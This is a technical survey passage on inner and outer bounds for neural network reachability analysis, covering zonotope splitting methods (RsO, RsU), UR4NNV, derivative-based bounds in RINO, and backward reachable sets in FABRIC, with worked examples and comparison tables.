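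Both methods build Ẑ without computing S. They shrink each generator gⱼ of Z by a factor αⱼ between 0 and 1 and move the centre. Kopetzki and Günnemann reason that the piece and the original zonotope have similar shapes, so their generators should point in similar directions.

(Anyone who implements the method from the paper should check one detail. The printed test for coordinates that are never positive uses the lower end of the range, and the test for those that are never negative uses the upper end. The two ends need to change places, or the program would set every unstable coordinate to zero.)

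### The outer bound: trimming each multiplier

Take a coordinate d that must be non-negative in the chosen quadrant. Its largest value over Z is u_d, which occurs when every multiplier is at its most favourable end. Moving the multiplier of gⱼ to its other end lowers the coordinate by 2|g_{j,d}|. If the result is negative, then part of that multiplier's range never occurs in S, and RsO removes it. The paper's formula for the share that remains simplifies to

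α_{j,d} = min(1, u_d / (2|g_{j,d}|)).

For a coordinate that must be non-positive, −l_d replaces u_d. A generator with g_{j,d} = 0 keeps the factor 1. RsO computes this share for every coordinate and uses the smallest as αⱼ. It then moves the centre by (1 − αⱼ)gⱼ, towards the end of the range it kept.

To prove that Ẑ contains S, take any point c + Σβⱼgⱼ in S, and reverse the sign of gⱼ if necessary so that g_{j,d} is positive. The other generators can raise coordinate d to at most u_d − g_{j,d}, so the coordinate can be non-negative only if

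βⱼ ≥ 1 − u_d/g_{j,d} = 1 − 2αⱼ.

Every point of S therefore has βⱼ between 1 − 2αⱼ and 1. This interval is centred at 1 − αⱼ and extends αⱼ to each side, which matches the range given by the new centre and the shrunken generator. The argument for non-positive coordinates is symmetric.

The paper's example is the leaning zonotope from the first section, with centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). Its first coordinate is always positive and its second runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so the quadrants cut it into two pieces. For the piece with a non-negative second coordinate, u₂ = 4.5. The factor for the generator (2, 3) is 4.5/6 = 0.75, and the other two generators keep their full length. The centre moves by a quarter of (2, 3) to (6.5, 1.75). The new zonotope's second coordinate runs from −1 to 4.5.

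The trimmed multipliers stay between −1 and 1, so Ẑ also lies inside Z. Ẑ and S are therefore identical within the quadrant, and all the excess lies outside it. In the example, Ẑ has an area of 36 and S has an area of about 29.67. The difference is a strip below the horizontal axis. RsO does not fill the notch on the upper left side of the output set, which any convex bound would have to fill. But it passes the strip on to the next layer, even though a ReLU cannot return negative values.

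The bound is tighter for the piece with a non-positive second coordinate. RsO shrinks (2, 3) by 5/12 and encloses the piece in a zonotope whose second coordinate runs from −2.5 to 1. Setting that coordinate to zero removes the excess and leaves the segment of the first axis from 1 to 8.67, which is exactly what ReLU produces from this piece. The parallelogram rule instead uses a single zonotope for the whole output set, whose second coordinate reaches down to −1.61.

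The small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a bad case for RsO. Its diamond has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both coordinates run from −2 to 2. Every factor is 2/2 = 1, so RsO uses the whole diamond for each of the four quadrants. For the quadrant where both coordinates are non-negative, the last layer adds them unchanged, and their sum over the diamond runs from −2 to 2. The other quadrants give outputs within that range, so RsO returns [−2, 2].

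Kopetzki and Günnemann point out that their outer bounds always lie inside those of AI², a zonotope-based verifier from 2018. That claim does not extend to the parallelogram rule, which gives [−1, 3] here. Neither this range nor RsO's contains the other, but RsO's upper end is exact, and the overlap of its range with the interval bound [0, 4] is exactly [0, 2].

### An exact cut with one more multiplier

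The excess outside the quadrant is the price of insisting on an ordinary zonotope. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, prove that the part of a zonotope on one side of a flat cut is exactly a constrained zonotope, which is a zonotope whose multipliers must also satisfy some linear equations. Each cut takes one extra multiplier and one equation. For the upper piece of the leaning zonotope, the equation is

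1 + 3β₂ + 0.5β₃ = 2.25(1 + β₄).

The left side is the second coordinate. The right side runs from 0 to 4.5 as β₄ goes from −1 to 1, so the equation allows exactly the points on or above the axis.

This equation also gives RsO's answer. β₂ is lowest, at −0.5, when β₃ = 1 and β₄ = −1, so its range shrinks to 0.75 times its previous length. Raghuraman and Koeln use an algorithm that narrows the multipliers' ranges this way, one equation at a time. The idea is older than neural network verification. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) applies it to ordinary computer programs, where a test such as "if y ≥ 0" restricts the multipliers of the variables in the branch that follows.

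RsO keeps the narrowed ranges and drops the equation. This makes the next layer easier to process, because finding a coordinate's exact range in a constrained zonotope takes two linear programs, as it does in a star set.

### The inner bound: a linear program

RsU can't use trimming, because even a correctly trimmed zonotope may stick out of the quadrant. Raghuraman and Koeln note that inner approximation is generally considered the harder problem. RsU solves it as an optimisation. It looks for factors αᵢ and shifts δᵢ that

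maximise α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

subject to

- 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 and |δᵢ| ≤ 1 − αᵢ for every generator,
- ĉ_d − Σᵢ αᵢ|g_{i,d}| ≥ 0 for every coordinate that must be non-negative, and
- ĉ_d + Σᵢ αᵢ|g_{i,d}| ≤ 0 for every coordinate that must be non-positive,

where ĉ = c + Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ is the new centre. Replacing |δᵢ| ≤ 1 − αᵢ with two inequalities makes this a linear program with 2n unknowns.

The proof that Ẑ lies inside S is short. A point of Ẑ has the form ĉ + Σβᵢαᵢgᵢ with each βᵢ between −1 and 1, which equals

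c + Σᵢ (δᵢ + αᵢβᵢ)gᵢ.

The absolute value of δᵢ + αᵢβᵢ is at most (1 − αᵢ) + αᵢ = 1, so the point lies in Z. The other two constraints keep all of Ẑ in the quadrant.

In the upper piece of the leaning zonotope, it is best to push the centre up as far as the factors allow, with δ₂ = 1 − α₂ and δ₃ = 1 − α₃. The condition on the second coordinate then becomes

6α₂ + α₃ ≤ 4.5.

A unit of α₃ uses less of this allowance than a unit of α₂, so the program sets α₃ = 1, which leaves α₂ = 3.5/6 = 7/12. The generator (3, 0) keeps its full length. The centre moves to about (6.83, 2.25), and the second coordinate runs from 0 to 4.5.

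| Upper piece | Exact | RsO | RsU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for (2, 3) | – | 0.75 | 0.583 |
| Centre | – | (6.5, 1.75) | (6.83, 2.25) |
| First coordinate | [2, 11] | [2, 11] | [2.67, 11] |
| Second coordinate | [0, 4.5] | [−1, 4.5] | [0, 4.5] |
| Area | 29.67 | 36 | 29.33 |

RsU loses only about 1 per cent of the area, a small triangle in the lower left corner. For the lower piece, it shrinks (2, 3) to a quarter of its length and returns the axis from 1 to 8, which includes the whisker from (1, 0) to (2, 0). For both pieces together, the Hausdorff error is 0.4 for the inner bound and 1 for the outer bound.

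On the small network, RsU returns [0, 2], the exact output set. Even if we didn't know the exact set, we could conclude that the largest output is 2, because RsO proves that no output exceeds 2 and RsU proves that 2 occurs. We would know only that the smallest output is between −2 and 0.

### Why the sum of factors is a poor measure of size

Kopetzki and Günnemann would ideally find the inner zonotope with the largest volume. The sum of the factors is easier to compute, but a set with no volume can have a larger sum than a set with positive volume.

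For example, in the hidden layer of the small network, the true piece in the quadrant where both coordinates are non-negative is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The constraints reduce to 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, so lengthening the generator (1, 1) uses twice as much of the limit as lengthening (1, −1). The program therefore chooses α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, which gives the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), with a factor sum of 1 and zero area. Choosing α₁ = 1/4 and α₂ = 1/2 gives a sum of only 0.75 but a rectangle of area 1, half the area of the triangle.

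RsU also finds line segments in the two mixed-sign quadrants, and setting the negative coordinate to zero turns them into the triangle's other two sides. Its inner bound on the hidden layer is therefore only the triangle's outline. The final answer is still exact because the last layer adds the two coordinates, and the points on the outline give every possible sum.

A year before RsU, Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019) used the same objective for a different problem in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*. They wanted a set of starting states from which a physical system would stay within its limits, and they also scaled a zonotope's generators with a linear program. They call the sum a heuristic and explain that the exact volume formula is combinatorial. The formula adds one determinant for every way of choosing as many generators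 as there are dimensions, so 20 generators in 10 dimensions require 184,756 determinants. In one test with 16 random generators, the linear program gave only seven of them a scaling factor above 0.01.

Collapsed sets appear in other fields too. *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Energetic Flexibility from Distributed Energy Resources* (2017) fits zonotopes inside polytopes that describe how far electrical devices can shift their consumption. To prevent collapse, it adds a constraint that forces the zonotope to contain a full-dimensional object such as a box. In *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024), which deals with differential equations, processing the generators in a bad order can shrink the inner set to one dimension.

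A simple version of the remedy for RsU would set a minimum for every factor. With a minimum of 0.1, the program would choose α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.8 for the triangle and obtain an area of 0.64. With a minimum above 1/3, no solution would exist for this piece and RsU would lose it.

### Lost points do not come back

The proof that RsU is sound over many layers mirrors the one for outer bounds. If every point in the current set comes from a real input, so does every point the next layer produces from it, and RsU keeps only some of those. Over successive layers, an inner bound loses real points, along with everything later layers would have computed from them, whereas an outer bound accumulates false points.

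We can see the loss by giving the small network a different ending. Write p = ReLU(s) and q = ReLU(t) for its hidden neurons, and let a second hidden layer of four neurons compute

y = −|p − q| − |p + q − 1|.

The true output set is [−3, 0]. The maximum of 0 occurs only at p = q = 0.5, which is in the interior of the triangle. On the outline that RsU kept, y is at most −1. So even with no error in the second layer, RsU would return [−3, −1] and miss a third of the range. Running the network once on the input (0.5, 0) gives the missing value of 0.

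A small inner bound is therefore still correct, but it refutes few properties. If it does not refute a property, the property may be true, or RsU may have dropped the points that violate it several layers earlier.

### The number of pieces and the two caps

A zonotope with D unstable coordinates has up to 2ᴰ pieces, and the next layer may cut each of them again, so in the worst case RsO and RsU produce as many pieces as exact star sets. Many quadrants contain no points of Z. RsU skips these quadrants because its linear program has no solution there. The factors in RsO's formula are positive whether or not a piece exists, so unless the program checks for empty quadrants separately, RsO can produce pieces for them that loosen the outer bound.

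The number of generators in each zonotope at least doesn't grow, because shrinking a generator doesn't add a new one. For a 784-pixel image, the initial zonotope has 784 generators and each final piece has at most 784, whereas the parallelogram rule adds one for every unstable neuron.

Kopetzki and Günnemann use two caps, A and B, to limit how many zonotopes the methods create and keep. To stay within the caps, RsO covers several pieces with one larger zonotope, because a dropped piece might contain real outputs. RsU can safely drop pieces but can't merge them, because a zonotope around two pieces may include points between them that the network never produces.

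Limiting the leaning zonotope to one output zonotope shows both effects. RsU would keep the upper piece and lose the whisker, raising its Hausdorff error from 0.4 to 1.67. RsO would need to cover the upper piece and the segment along the axis together. The smallest upright box that covers both would have an area of 55, nearly twice that of the true set, and would fill in the notch again.

RsU's result also depends on which pieces it keeps. The paper's text describes dropping the smallest ones, but its pseudocode stops adding pieces when it reaches the cap, so the order of the quadrants affects the result. On the small network, keeping only the quadrant with two non-negative coordinates gives {2}, while keeping either quadrant with mixed signs gives all of [0, 2]. All the inner pieces have zero area, so size can't be used to choose between them.

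The time saved over an exact method depends on the size of the input set. Kopetzki and Günnemann timed the computation for 29 samples from the iris data set, which describes each flower by four measurements. Their approximations took under 3 milliseconds and the exact method about 15, a difference too small to matter much in practice. But with a perturbation of 0.02, the exact method ran for more than three days, probably because the larger input set made more neurons unstable.

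### Following one random branch at a time

A later method, *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), saves work by following one piece through the whole network, then starting again with another. Liang, Wu and colleagues describe it as the first use of inner bounds to verify neural networks, although RsU had appeared four years earlier. UR4NNV stores a polytope as a list of its corners instead of a centre and generators. A linear layer moves each corner. ReLU then acts on one coordinate at a time, and if some corners are positive in that coordinate and others negative, the method picks one side at random.

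- To keep the upper side, it leaves the positive corners in place. It replaces each negative corner with a point where a line from that corner to a positive one crosses zero.
- To keep the lower side, it moves the negative corners straight onto the zero plane, as ReLU does, and replaces each positive corner with a crossing point.

Every crossing point lies on a line between two corners, so it belongs to the polytope. The new corners therefore all lie in the true image of one side. That image is convex, so it contains the whole new polytope. The number of corners never grows, and a layer with D coordinates and M corners takes on the order of DM² steps.

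Each negative corner usually has several crossing points to choose from, and the choice affects how much of the set is kept. In the small network, the diamond has corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Suppose UR4NNV keeps the upper side both times. If it replaces (−2, 0) with (0, 0), it gets the full triangle and the exact range [0, 2]. If it replaces (−2, 0) with (0, 2) and then (0, −2) with (2, 0), it gets the same line segment as RsU, and the only output is 2. To avoid this, UR4NNV chooses points far from those it has already chosen, but the first choice is random.

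Storing corners limits the method to networks with few inputs. A box over five inputs has 32 corners, but the box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴. A zonotope describes the same box with only 784 generators.

Liang and colleagues tested UR4NNV on 44 pairings of a safety property with an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. It refuted the property in 39 of them, where a refutation required only one success in 20 runs of at most one minute each. Exact star sets settled 38 pairings with a limit of 12 hours, the exact solver Marabou settled all 44, and three outer-bound methods settled none.

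That last result reflects the choice of test more than the quality of the outer bounds. According to Marabou, the property was false in 43 of the 44 cases, and an outer bound normally can't refute a property. Comparing against methods that search for single bad inputs, such as random sampling or gradient-based attacks, would have been more informative, but the experiments did not include any.

Running UR4NNV first and passing only the undecided cases to an exact solver cut total time from 14.6 to 3.0 hours for Marabou and by 88 per cent for exact star sets.

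Liang and colleagues prove that the convex hull of the polytopes from infinitely many randomized runs contains the exact output set of the ReLU step. The most reliable version lacks this guarantee. It processed the coordinates in random order but always kept the upper side, and it found a violation in all ten cases that the team used to compare versions, while the basic version found violations in five.

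If no run refutes the property, UR4NNV reports a confidence level, which is the share of sampled inputs whose outputs lie in the convex hull of the inner polytopes found so far. This is not the probability that the property is true. The hull can include outputs that no inner polytope contains, and the confidence level gives no information about sampled outputs outside the hull or outputs that no sample reached.

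One property in the experiments forbids strong turns when two aircraft are far apart vertically. UR4NNV reported a confidence of around 40 per cent for this property, although Marabou and the exact star method had both found that the same network violates it. With more runs, the confidence levelled off instead of rising towards 100 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the exponential number of small pieces, and they recommend the method mainly for refuting properties.

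### Inner bounds on sets of inputs

More recent work often looks for inner bounds on a preimage, the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs inner and outer bounds on preimages, much as RsU and RsO do on output sets.

An inner bound on a preimage is easier to certify than one on an output set. If an outer bound on the outputs of a box lies inside the target set, then every input in the box maps into the target set, so the box is an inner bound on the preimage. The proof can use any outer-bound method from the earlier sections, and it doesn't require fitting one set inside another at each layer.

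*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this idea to find states from which a system with a neural network controller is certain to reach a target. One of its methods, SHARP, starts with a box that contains all such states and shrinks it. If the box has centre c and half-widths r, the inner box is c ± ρ·r, where ρ contains a separate factor between 0 and 1 for each dimension. The factors work as they do in RsU, except that the centre is fixed. SHARP has to compute many outer bounds as it searches for the factors.

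A second method, CRISP, needs fewer of these computations. It samples states, keeps those that provably reach the target, and uses them to propose a box, which it must then certify. Certification can fail if the true set has a hole, because the proposed box may cover the hole.

A loose outer bound makes the inner box smaller. Suppose we want inputs for which the small network's output is at most 1.8, and we shrink the input square by the same factor ρ on every side. The largest output is then 2ρ, so any ρ up to 0.9 meets the limit. But the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3ρ, so we can certify the square only up to ρ = 0.6.

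## Inner bounds from derivatives, and their use in control loops

RsU and UR4NNV build inner bounds for ReLU networks by splitting a set wherever a neuron switches. A network with a smooth activation function, such as tanh, has no switching points, but it has a derivative everywhere. If the derivative can't be too small, the output must change when the input does, which guarantees a range of outputs the network can actually produce.

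### How far the output must move

Suppose a single input x ranges from c − r to c + r, and the slope of f is always at least m > 0. Moving x from the centre to the upper end raises the output by at least mr, and moving it to the lower end lowers the output by at least mr. A continuous function takes every value in between, so the output set contains [f(c) − mr, f(c) + mr]. If the slope never exceeds M, each move changes the output by at most Mr, which gives the outer bound [f(c) − Mr, f(c) + Mr].

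On [−0.5, 0.5], the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), falls from 1 at the centre to 0.786 at the ends. The inner bound is therefore ±0.393 and the outer bound ±0.5. The exact range is ±0.462.

With several inputs, we can start at the centre and move the inputs one at a time, each in the direction that raises the output. Let rᵢ be the radius of input i, and let mᵢ and Mᵢ be lower and upper limits on the size of its slope, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, over the input box. Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, state both bounds in one theorem:

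[f(c) − Σ mᵢrᵢ, f(c) + Σ mᵢrᵢ] ⊆ f(X) ⊆ [f(c) − Σ Mᵢrᵢ, f(c) + Σ Mᵢrᵢ].

If, because of rounding, we know only that f(c) lies between a and b, the inner bound shrinks to [b − Σ mᵢrᵢ, a + Σ mᵢrᵢ] and the outer bound grows to [a − Σ Mᵢrᵢ, b + Σ Mᵢrᵢ].

The theorem also allows tighter limits on each slope. Because the inputs move one at a time, these limits need to hold only when the inputs earlier in the list are fixed at their centres. For example, a smooth variant of the small network is y = tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Its exact output range is −0.924 to 0.924.

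| Order of the list | Size of slope in x₁ | Size of slope in x₂ | Inner bound | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1.42 to 2 | 0 | ±0.71 | ±1 |
| x₂, x₁ | 1.57 to 2 | 0 to 0.58 | ±0.79 | ±1.29 |

Both rows are valid, so we can keep the better inner bound from one and the better outer bound from the other.

The tightness of the inner bound depends on the limits on the slopes, which usually come from applying an outer-bound method to the derivative. If that method gave x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ separate intervals of [−1, 1], it would allow a slope in x₁ as small as 0.84, and the inner bound would shrink to ±0.42.

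For a network with one output, an easier way to get an inner bound is to run the network at the two points where the moves end. The network can produce both of the resulting outputs and, by continuity, every value between them. This interval always contains the one from the theorem, and for tanh it is the exact range. The theorem is more useful when a single run can't be computed exactly, as with a differential equation, or when several outputs must take given values at once.

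### When the slope can be zero

An input adds nothing to the inner bound if the slope in that input can be zero. For f(x) = x² on [−1, 1], the slope runs from −2 to 2, so m = 0 and the inner bound contains only 0, although the exact range is [0, 1]. The small ReLU network has the same problem because its slope can be 0, 1 or 2 in x₁ and −1, 0 or 1 in x₂. The theorem's formula would return only {0} instead of [0, 2].

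The bound can be almost as poor when the slope is merely small somewhere. On [−3, 3], the slope of tanh falls to 0.0099 at the ends, so the inner bound is [−0.03, 0.03], while the exact range is [−0.995, 0.995].

Goubault and Putot reduce this loss by dividing the input box into nested rings around the centre. They multiply the smallest slope in each ring by the ring's thickness and add the results. With six rings of thickness 0.5, the inner bound for tanh on [−3, 3] grows from ±0.03 to ±0.747. The number of rings doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, unlike the number of pieces produced by splitting every side of the box.

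(The printed formula needs one more condition. It uses only the size of the slope, so the slope must also keep the same sign over the whole box. For x² with two rings, the formula gives [−0.5, 0.5], although x² is never negative.)

Their other refinement uses the second derivative. It splits f into a linear part and a remainder, then shrinks the range of the linear part by the outer bound on the remainder. For f(x) = 1 + x + x² + x³ on [−0.25, 0.25], the linear part 1 + x covers [0.75, 1.25] and the remainder lies between 0 and 0.109. Raising the lower end by 0.109 gives the inner bound [0.859, 1.25]. The exact range is [0.797, 1.328].

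The theorem gives an inner bound of only [0.875, 1.125] here, partly because bounding the slope with intervals gives a minimum of 0.5, when the true minimum is 0.6875. With the true value, the inner bound would be [0.828, 1.172].

### Why inner bounds on separate outputs do not combine

Outer bounds on separate outputs always combine into an outer box, but inner bounds don't always combine into an inner box, because each output may need a different input to reach its desired value.

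In the small network, the theorem gives the exact range [−2, 2] for both s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. But the pairs (s, t) fill only the diamond, which excludes (2, 2) because s and t reach their maxima at opposite values of x₂.

Goubault and Putot repair this by assigning each input to one output. An output must then be able to reach every value in its interval using only its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. The other inputs can push the output away from its central value by at most the sum of their Mⱼrⱼ, and its own inputs can push it back by at least the sum of their mⱼrⱼ. The guaranteed interval for output i is therefore

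fᵢ(c) ± (Σ mⱼrⱼ over its own inputs − Σ Mⱼrⱼ over the other inputs),

provided the bracket is not negative.

The case of two inputs and two outputs, with x₁ assigned to the first output and x₂ to the second, shows why these intervals form a joint box. Let z₁ and z₂ be any target values from the two intervals. For every x₂ there is an x₁ that makes the first output equal z₁, and for every x₁ there is an x₂ that makes the second output equal z₂. Together these choices define a continuous map from the input box to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some input pair unchanged, and at that pair both outputs equal their targets.

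The slides for Goubault and Putot (2022), in *RINO*, work through an example with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1:

f₁ = 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4 and f₂ = x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4.

Each output has a slope between 6.8 and 9.2 in its own input and between −0.4 and 0.4 in the other. Considered separately, each output covers at least ±0.68. The joint inner box is smaller, at ±(0.68 − 0.04) = ±0.64 in both directions, and the outer box is ±0.96.

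This example works well because each output depends mainly on one input. For s and t, both slopes have size 1, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 and the joint box shrinks to the point (0, 0), although the diamond contains the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Goubault and Putot give another example in which the inner interval for each output is ±0.38, close to the outer ±0.42, but the joint box is empty.

Changing coordinates before applying the rule often helps. The method multiplies the outputs by the inverse of the matrix of slopes at the centre, so that each new output depends mainly on one input. It then applies the rule and maps the resulting box back to the original coordinates, which generally gives a skewed box. For s and t, the new outputs are x₁ and x₂, so the inner box is the full input square, and mapping it back gives the whole diamond.

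If a network has more outputs than inputs, changing coordinates doesn't help, because the output set has no volume and so can't contain even a skewed box.

### Forward inner bounds in a control loop

In a control loop, the outputs at one step are the inputs of the next, so an inner bound must hold for all outputs jointly. A box made from a separate inner interval for each output may contain states that the system never reaches, and every later step would then start from a set that includes them.

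Two methods extend inner bounds over many steps. The first computes a joint inner box at each step and uses it as the next input set, so once a box is empty, all later boxes are empty too. The second treats all k steps as one function of the starting state and applies the theorem to that function. It needs only outer bounds on the final state and its derivatives, so the inner bound can be empty at one step and nonempty at a later one, but the derivatives take longer to compute. On a five-variable model of honeybees choosing a nest site, the first method took 1.7 seconds and became imprecise within 800 steps, while the second took 57 seconds and followed the system for 1,500 steps.

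The tool RINO applies these ideas to control loops with a neural network controller. It encloses the plant's motion with Taylor expansions in time and the network's outputs with zonotopes, and it computes the derivatives automatically. The activation functions must be differentiable, so RINO handles sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU.

In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot tested the method on a set of standard control problems: Mountain Car (in a continuous and a step-by-step version), TORA, an adaptive cruise controller (ACC), and five small systems (B1 to B5). In Mountain Car, a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. TORA is a cart on a spring, which the controller steadies by turning a weighted arm. The table gives the bounds at the end of the run.

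| Loop | Variable | Outer bound | Inner bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, step by step | position | [−0.871, −0.683] | [−0.825, −0.730] |
| | velocity | [−0.0269, −0.0141] | [−0.0237, −0.0173] |
| Mountain Car, continuous | position | [−0.782, −0.647] | none |
| | velocity | [−0.0194, −0.0094] | none |
| TORA, tanh controller | cart position | [0.0225, 0.0483] | [0.0291, 0.0418] |
| | cart velocity | [−0.808, −0.780] | [−0.804, −0.785] |
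| | arm angle | [−0.372, −0.343] | none |
| | arm speed | [0.307, 0.332] | none |

The inner intervals that RINO found in these loops were between 49 and 70 per cent as wide as the outer ones. Across the main results, it found an inner interval for only 11 of 28 variables, and it found none for B2, B5 and B1 with a tanh controller. The slides leave the loss of accuracy on continuous Mountain Car as an open question.

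One reason for the failures is the shape of the true set. In B1, the set of position and velocity pairs shrinks almost to a curve after a while, which leaves little room inside it for a box of any orientation. Reducing the time step from 0.05 to 0.01 also caused RINO to miss the one inner interval it had found for B1 with a sigmoid controller, because it had to enclose the state more often and each enclosure added error.

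When an inner bound exists, it can settle a question the outer bound leaves open. For B1 with the sigmoid controller, Goubault and Putot asked whether the first variable always stays below 1. The outer bound exceeded 1, which could have been a false alarm, but the inner bound did too, so the violation was real.

RINO was 39 to 501 times as fast as Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes only outer bounds, and the two tools' bounds were of similar width overall. Part of RINO's speed advantage comes from longer time steps, because Verisig 2.0 mostly failed with steps of 0.05, so it ran with much shorter ones. With steps of 0.01, RINO was still 7 to 235 times as fast.

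The TORA comparison needs caution because the two tools' outer bounds on the arm's final speed with the tanh controller don't overlap. RINO gives [0.307, 0.332] and Verisig 2.0 gives [0.492, 0.524], so they can't both contain the true outputs of the same loop. The tools may have analysed different loops. RINO's benchmark list has the controller acting every 0.1 seconds, while the rules of the ARCH competition, an annual comparison of such tools, specify 0.5 seconds.

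### Certifying a backward set with a forward one

Forward analysis finds the states that the control loop can reach from its initial states, while backward analysis finds the states that lead to a target. The latter is a preimage problem for the whole loop, including the physics.

For systems with disturbances, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, from March 2026, distinguishes the states that must reach a target, whatever the disturbance, from the states that may reach it under some disturbance. To show that a system reaches its goal, we need an inner bound on the states that must reach the goal, and to show that it avoids danger, we need an outer bound on the states that may reach the unsafe region.

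Suppose a control loop has one state x, a controller that outputs u = −x/2, and a disturbance e between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state is x + u + e, and the target is [−0.5, 0.5]. Every state in [−0.8, 0.8] lands in the target whatever the disturbance, because 0.8/2 + 0.1 = 0.5. Every state in [−1.2, 1.2] lands there for at least some disturbances.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* certifies an inner "must" set by applying the preimage test from the previous section to the whole control loop. The method accepts a proposed box of states if an outer bound on the states reachable from it in one step, under any disturbance, lies inside the target. To cover several steps, it repeats the test with the accepted box as the new target.

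In the example, suppose we propose the box [−0.6, 0.6]. A forward method that keeps the link between x and u finds next states within ±0.4 and accepts the box. A method that bounds x and u separately gets ±(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = ±1 and rejects it. The largest centred box this second method could accept is about ±0.27, a third of the true width.

The proposals come from searching inside an outer bound on the backward set. FABRIC computes this bound by using a mixed-integer solver to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable among states whose next state can lie in the target. The program represents the plant's nonlinear functions with polyhedral enclosures, which are loose at first because they have to cover the whole operating region. FABRIC then replaces the operating region with the box formed by the lowest and highest values and runs the program again with tighter enclosures,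 repeating until the improvement becomes small.

SHARP and CRISP, described earlier, shrink a centred box or fit one among sampled states that succeed. A third method, CLEAN, looks for the largest box that contains no sampled state that fails. It suits sets with holes, but each failed sample adds binary variables to the program.

### How large the backward sets are

The FABRIC team compared its inner sets with those of *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025), which also encloses the plant's dynamics from outside and finds inner backward sets by solving mixed-integer programs. The team reimplemented BURNS from the paper. All methods worked back five steps from the goal.

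| Loop, with the smallest controller | BURNS: volume | BURNS: time | CRISP: volume | CRISP: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 4 variables | 0.00064 | 33 s | 0.00038 | 9 s |
| Unicycle car, 4 variables | none | 606 s | 0.019 | 137 s |
| Attitude control, 6 variables | none | 558 s | 0.00069 | 5,297 s |

BURNS found the larger set on TORA, but on the harder loops it found no set with any volume. In the attitude problem, it had to sample a six-dimensional region and ran into memory limits at 50 million samples. The new methods sample only from the outer backward set, which is much smaller. SHARP succeeded on every loop, but on the attitude problem it took five hours and returned a set about a fifth the size of CRISP's.

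(The paper calls BURNS the only existing tool for inner reachable sets of nonlinear loops. That can hold only for backward sets, since RINO had computed forward ones in 2022. Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, also compute inner backward sets for nonlinear plants, and use them to choose controls that reach the goal.)

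The baseline for outer sets was HyBReach-MILP, from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). With repeated tightening, FABRIC's outer sets were about 3.5 times smaller on TORA, at least 40 times smaller on the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on the attitude problem. The differences are this large partly because HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit and reported unfinished bounds.

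These experiments don't show how much of the true sets the inner bounds cover. The inner sets lead to the goal and the outer sets lead to the unsafe region, so they don't bound the same set from inside and outside.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, compute both bounds on one set. They look for the states from which some choice of controls can keep a system within its limits forever, where a neural network models part of the physics. Their method divides the state space into boxes that are certainly inside this set, certainly outside it or undecided. The boxes certainly inside form the inner bound, and adding the undecided ones gives the outer bound. This method also uses outer bounds to certify the inner set. It accepts a group of boxes when, for each box, it finds one control for which an outer bound on the next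 states stays within the group.

### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC combines the two directions by dividing a run of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) had outlined the idea in January. If the outer forward set after F steps lies inside the inner "must" set for the remaining B steps, the system reaches its goal. For safety, every forward set must lie outside the unsafe region, and the last one must also lie outside that region's outer "may" sets.

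Splitting the run into forward and backward parts can save time because, over a long forward run, the enclosures loosen and the programs that tighten them grow. But backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so the team ran only a few steps backward: 5 of 20 on TORA, 3 of 50 on the unicycle and 2 of 10 on the attitude problem.

| Loop, with the largest controller | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
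|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3 s | 17 s | 9 s |
| Unicycle car | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward run is enough to check both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the last two columns. FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the unicycle, but took about twice as long on the attitude problem and almost eight times as long on TORA. The backward steps save time only when the forward analysis is slow and the inner backward set is fairly quick to find.

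### What the 2026 competition tools do

Inner sets play little part in the ARCH competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, handled 12 control problems. All four rely on outer forward sets to prove properties.

To disprove a property, CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the property, CORA repeats it with an outer bound, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. JuliaReach also encloses the path from a single starting point. If the whole enclosure lies outside the safe set at some moment, the violation is certain. An outer bound can disprove a property in this exceptional case, which avoids the difficulty of fitting a joint inner box. JuliaReach disproved the double pendulum's safety property this way in 0.4 seconds, starting from the highest corner of the initial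 set.

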